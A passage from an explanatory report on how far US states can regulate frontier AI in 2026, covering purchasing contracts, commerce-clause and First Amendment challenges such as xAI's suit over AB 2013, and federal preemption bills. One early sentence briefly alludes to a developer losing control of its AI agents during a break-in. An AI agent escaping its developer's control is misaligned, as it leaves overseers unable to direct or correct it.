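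A city buying a model could almost certainly require the developer to report any leak of the city's data. It could probably also ask for safety tests of that model, even though the developer sells it to other customers. Requiring the developer to audit all its models, including ones the city would never use, would look much more like regulation.

A contract that required notice only of incidents involving the state's own software wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in. A state could write a broader clause and argue that it shouldn't trust its data to a company that loses control of its agents. That seems a reasonable concern for a buyer, but no court has ruled on that argument.

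Newsom's plan to exclude companies over court findings on privacy or civil liberties looks much like the Wisconsin policy in *Gould*. This may not matter yet, because the ruling depended on a detailed federal labor law, and Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. The White House's proposals for such a law would also leave states free to set terms for their own purchases.

If a court decided that a purchasing term was regulation, it would judge the term like any other state rule, and one that treated all companies alike might well survive. But California has made it harder to claim that it is only acting as a buyer. Its March order calls public purchasing "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior," and a developer's lawyers would surely quote this to argue that the state is regulating.

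## Can this power be overruled?

Courts can strike down a state's rules, Congress can override them, and a state can take powers away from its own cities. As of early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois still had their frontier safety laws. The clearest retreat was in Colorado, which replaced a broader law on AI discrimination while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it.

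### From pork to frontier models

The leading modern case on the Dormant Commerce Clause is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states, and producers estimated that complying would raise their costs by 9.2%. The producers lost in the Supreme Court, but the justices disagreed about why, which leaves some room for a challenge to an AI law.

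Courts almost always strike down a state law that favors local businesses over outsiders. SB 53 looks safe because its thresholds don't depend on where a developer is based, and most of the companies it burdens are Californian. A challenger might do better against New York or Illinois, because nearly all the large developers that must file and pay fees there are based elsewhere. But in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court let Maryland stop oil refiners from running gas stations, even though all the affected refiners were from out of state. A developer would probably need evidence that lawmakers chose the thresholds to protect a local rival.

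The pork producers relied mainly on a different argument, that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule, since many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere. But Justice Gorsuch's opinion left room for a narrower rule against directly regulating out-of-state transactions that have no connection to the state. Under that rule, a federal appeals court in 2025 blocked a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because it reached sales that manufacturers made outside Minnesota.

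SB 53 has a weakness here because, as written, it covers companies with no staff or customers in California. A company in Austin that passes both thresholds would have to send the state summaries of its internal risks, even if it used its best model only in-house. New York avoided this problem by covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

California's best answer is that no such company exists. Every large American developer has employees or customers in the state, and judges are reluctant to strike down a law over a hypothetical case. *Ross* also helps California, because the Court let the state regulate pork sold there even though the farmers did all their work in other states. The comparison is imperfect because the pork law applied only to sales in California, while SB 53's duties don't depend on a sale. The legislature could fix most of this by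 copying New York's wording.

Under the last test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Ross*, three justices thought judges couldn't weigh the price of pork against voters' moral objections to cruelty, but six were willing to keep some form of balancing, and five thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden. Justice Amy Coney Barrett was one of the five, but she voted against the producers because she saw no way to compare their costs with a moral benefit. She might be more willing to weigh the costs and benefits of an AI safety law, because fewer deaths and less damage are easier to compare with money.

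The developers' best argument would be that the benefits are unproven. There is little evidence that SB 53 has changed how anyone trains or tests a model. If many states passed similar laws, the costs would add up. The state would answer that the costs so far are tiny for companies of this size.

In a rough break-even calculation, whether the law is worth its cost depends heavily on how large a disaster a judge considers plausible. If eight developers each spent $2 million a year, the law would cost $16 million a year. To break even, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1.6 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of a disclosure law. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.016 points would be enough. Nobody can measure either effect, which is a good reason for judges to leave the choice to legislators.

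No court has yet applied these tests to a frontier safety law. On the current precedents, the state would probably win.

### The First Amendment case against disclosure

The most advanced legal challenge to a California AI law concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists some of the 12 topics a summary must cover, including where the data came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no minimum company size. It also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

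xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company makes three main claims:

- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the court to apply *strict scrutiny*, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a closely fitted law.
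- **Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. A trade secret can count as property, and it loses its value once competitors know it. xAI says even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.
- **Vagueness.** xAI says the law doesn't make clear how much it has to disclose.

California treats the summaries as ordinary facts about a product, which help people choose between AI systems. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes a brief in which Bonta calls this "classic commercial speech," which the state has more freedom to regulate. His lawyers also say that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

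Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. On the early record, he treated the summaries as commercial speech, applied a less demanding test called *intermediate scrutiny*, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force.

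The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the court's reasoning could affect SB 53, which also depends on disclosure. A developer could argue that SB 53 is worse than AB 2013 because it demands opinions as well as facts. A dataset's source is a fact, but whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe is partly a matter of judgment. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't require online companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The companies would have sent those reports to the state on request, so SB 53's confidential filings might not be safe from a similar challenge.

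California could argue that the case doesn't apply to SB 53. The children's law made companies judge which speech was harmful, whereas SB 53 is mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets developers describe their own approach to risk and redact trade secrets from what they publish, so xAI's property claim would be much weaker against it.

A recent ruling on climate reporting suggests that the Ninth Circuit might uphold parts of a disclosure law and block others. In November, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change. If the court split SB 53 in a similar way, it could keep the incident reports, which mostly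 describe events, and remove the published risk assessments.

### Colorado changed its law before a ruling

xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. One of the department's arguments concerned an exemption for AI that companies use "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." As Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, explains, the department said this allowed intentional discrimination without the justification that the Constitution requires. That argument would be of no use against SB 53, which doesn't deal with race or sex.

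Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements," the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told Broadband Breakfast. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state scheduled an October hearing on the detailed rules (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

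The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but it can't be the whole explanation. Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once.

xAI has done less well when judges have actually ruled. In July it sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling didn't say whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed.

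### What Washington has tried

| Date | Federal measure | What it would do to state frontier laws | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in a budget bill | Stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Passed the House; removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Nothing directly; orders lawsuits and threatens funding | Intervention in Colorado; no court ruling |
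| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress to displace state rules on AI development | Recommendation only |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Displace laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Revised in November |
| November–December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Leave stronger state laws in place | Proposals only |

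The moratorium came closest to becoming law. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so senators turned the moratorium into a condition on new broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. She helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the Senate removed it on July 1.

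President Trump tried to get part of the same result without Congress through his executive order of December 11, 2025. Because a president can't repeal a state law, as EPIC's head, Alan Butler, pointed out a few days later, Trump used the order to tell federal agencies to pressure states in other ways.

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Its best-known case, against Colorado, ended without a judgment after the state rewrote its law. The department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53. Congress hasn't passed a federal AI law, so the department would have difficulty claiming that one overrides SB 53 and would have to rely largely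 on the same constitutional arguments as the companies.

The order also makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money left in a federal broadband program called BEAD. About $21 billion remained in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. An equal split among the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories would give each about $375 million, although the real shares vary widely.

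The threat has a weak legal basis. The order cites provisions on how the Commerce Department approves and uses BEAD money, as Lawfare notes, but Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created the program in 2021. The Supreme Court has long required Congress to state conditions on federal grants clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. The department planned to explain by March 11 what it considered an onerous law, but that guidance was still pending in late May. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* found it unclear how the department would enforce the threat.

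Threatening to withhold federal money seems to have worked at least once. Louisiana legislators stopped work on AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband money, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). Legislators who can't tell which laws count as onerous may decide that passing any AI law is too risky. California has much less reason to worry, because its budget is over $300 billion a year.

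The Federal Trade Commission took a third approach in July 2026, when it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the commission's theory is that a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. The federal ban on deception would then override the state's requirement. EPIC (2026) replied that obeying consumer-protection laws isn't deceptive and that the commission can't preempt state laws in this way. Even if the theory is right, it wouldn't apply to SB 53, which doesn't require developers to change a model's answers.

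### From a ceiling to a floor

Congress could override the states much more securely than the president can. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would have covered local laws too, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

A document from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, said the draft would preempt AB 2013 and "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between preempting a law and federalizing it. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new federal standards, but state legislatures couldn't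 have made those standards stricter.

Under the draft, developers would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, still called preemption a "generational mistake." He said the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms.

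The draft also doesn't make clear what counts as regulating development, as the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, has pointed out. Suppose a state bars chatbots from giving teenagers instructions for self-harm. That sounds like a rule about a product in use, but a company might comply by changing how it trains its model. A judge could therefore strike the rule down as regulating development or uphold it as regulating the product.

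The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan and others in July, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserved general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing. Eleven AI bills got through House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

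By contrast, Trahan's November revision would preempt only state laws that protect people less than the federal bill does. By early December there were two other serious proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and three House members' discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

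A federal floor would still lead to disputes about which law is stronger. Suppose Congress required developers to report a short list of incidents within 24 hours, while New York kept a longer list and a 72-hour deadline. The federal deadline would be stricter, but New York's law would cover more incidents. If a court compared the laws as a whole, New York might lose its entire reporting rule, but if it compared them duty by duty, New York could still require reports of the incidents that the federal list left out.

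Federal rules would probably also arrive slowly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028, almost three years after SB 53 took effect.

The executive branch can move faster and may make some state requirements less important without overriding them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors. Illinois won't require audits until a year later. If companies meet the federal deadline, the Illinois law may add less than its drafters expected, but it would still apply if a later president dropped the federal demand.

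### The powers Washington would leave alone

In his order, Trump asked his advisers to write a plan for Congress, but told them not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, state purchasing or, for the most part, data centers. Some later proposals have similar exceptions. The June draft would have left in place state laws on the use of AI, and the first FRONTIER Act protected state purchasing.

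These exceptions make political sense, because few members of Congress want to tell a county that it must accept a data center. But they protect permitting and purchasing, the powers that have done the least for model safety. SB 53, which deals directly with catastrophic risk, is the kind of law that the administration and the sponsors of the earlier bills set out to replace.

### What states take from their cities

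For cities, the greater threat is their own state legislature. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted on or after January 1, 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore couldn't require OpenAI to file a second safety plan with the city. SB 53 doesn't stop the city from choosing which AI products it buys, or its city attorney from suing a developer for deceiving the public.

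States differ widely in how much control they leave local governments over data centers. West Virginia went furthest in 2025, when it barred counties and cities from applying zoning, noise and other local rules to large state-certified data centers. In Texas, counties have no general zoning power, so they usually can't refuse a data center outside city limits just because residents don't want it. Michigan leaves zoning to local governments, but its rule against exclusionary zoning helped the developer of the Saline Township site overcome a local refusal.

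Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, took the opposite position in December 2025 and proposed a law to confirm that local governments can reject data centers. Legislators elsewhere could follow either example when they respond to the local votes of November 2026. A 2023 Michigan law lets the state's utility commission approve large wind and solar farms where local rules are stricter than the state's. A legislature that strongly wanted data centers could give a state agency the same power over them.

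### Which powers look durable

General laws that long predate AI, such as unfair-competition, nuisance and charity law, look the most secure. The White House framework and the first FRONTIER Act would both have left them in place. Congress could still shield developers from some lawsuits, as it shielded gun manufacturers in 2005. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

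California's ban on non-competes also looks safe, since none of these federal proposals targets it. SB 53's whistleblower protections are less secure, because Trahan's office listed whistleblower standards among the subjects the June draft would move to the federal level.

State control over electricity prices would probably survive any of these AI bills. The larger risk is that federal energy regulators will claim authority over how data centers connect to the grid, which they have so far declined to do. Local power over permits is secure from federal override but depends on each state legislature.

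The frontier safety laws are the most vulnerable to being overruled. The Ninth Circuit's pending decision in xAI's case is the ruling most likely to affect them soon. If the judges apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to list data sources, SB 53's requirement to publish risk assessments will be very hard to defend. If California wins, its power to require factual disclosures will be much stronger, although developers could still object to having to give opinions about risk.

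The two sides in Congress can probably block each other for now. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so a bill that simply displaces state laws would need some of their votes. A bill that lets states go further would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Unless the two sides compromise or a serious accident changes the politics, the state laws could well remain in force until Trump's term ends in January 2029.
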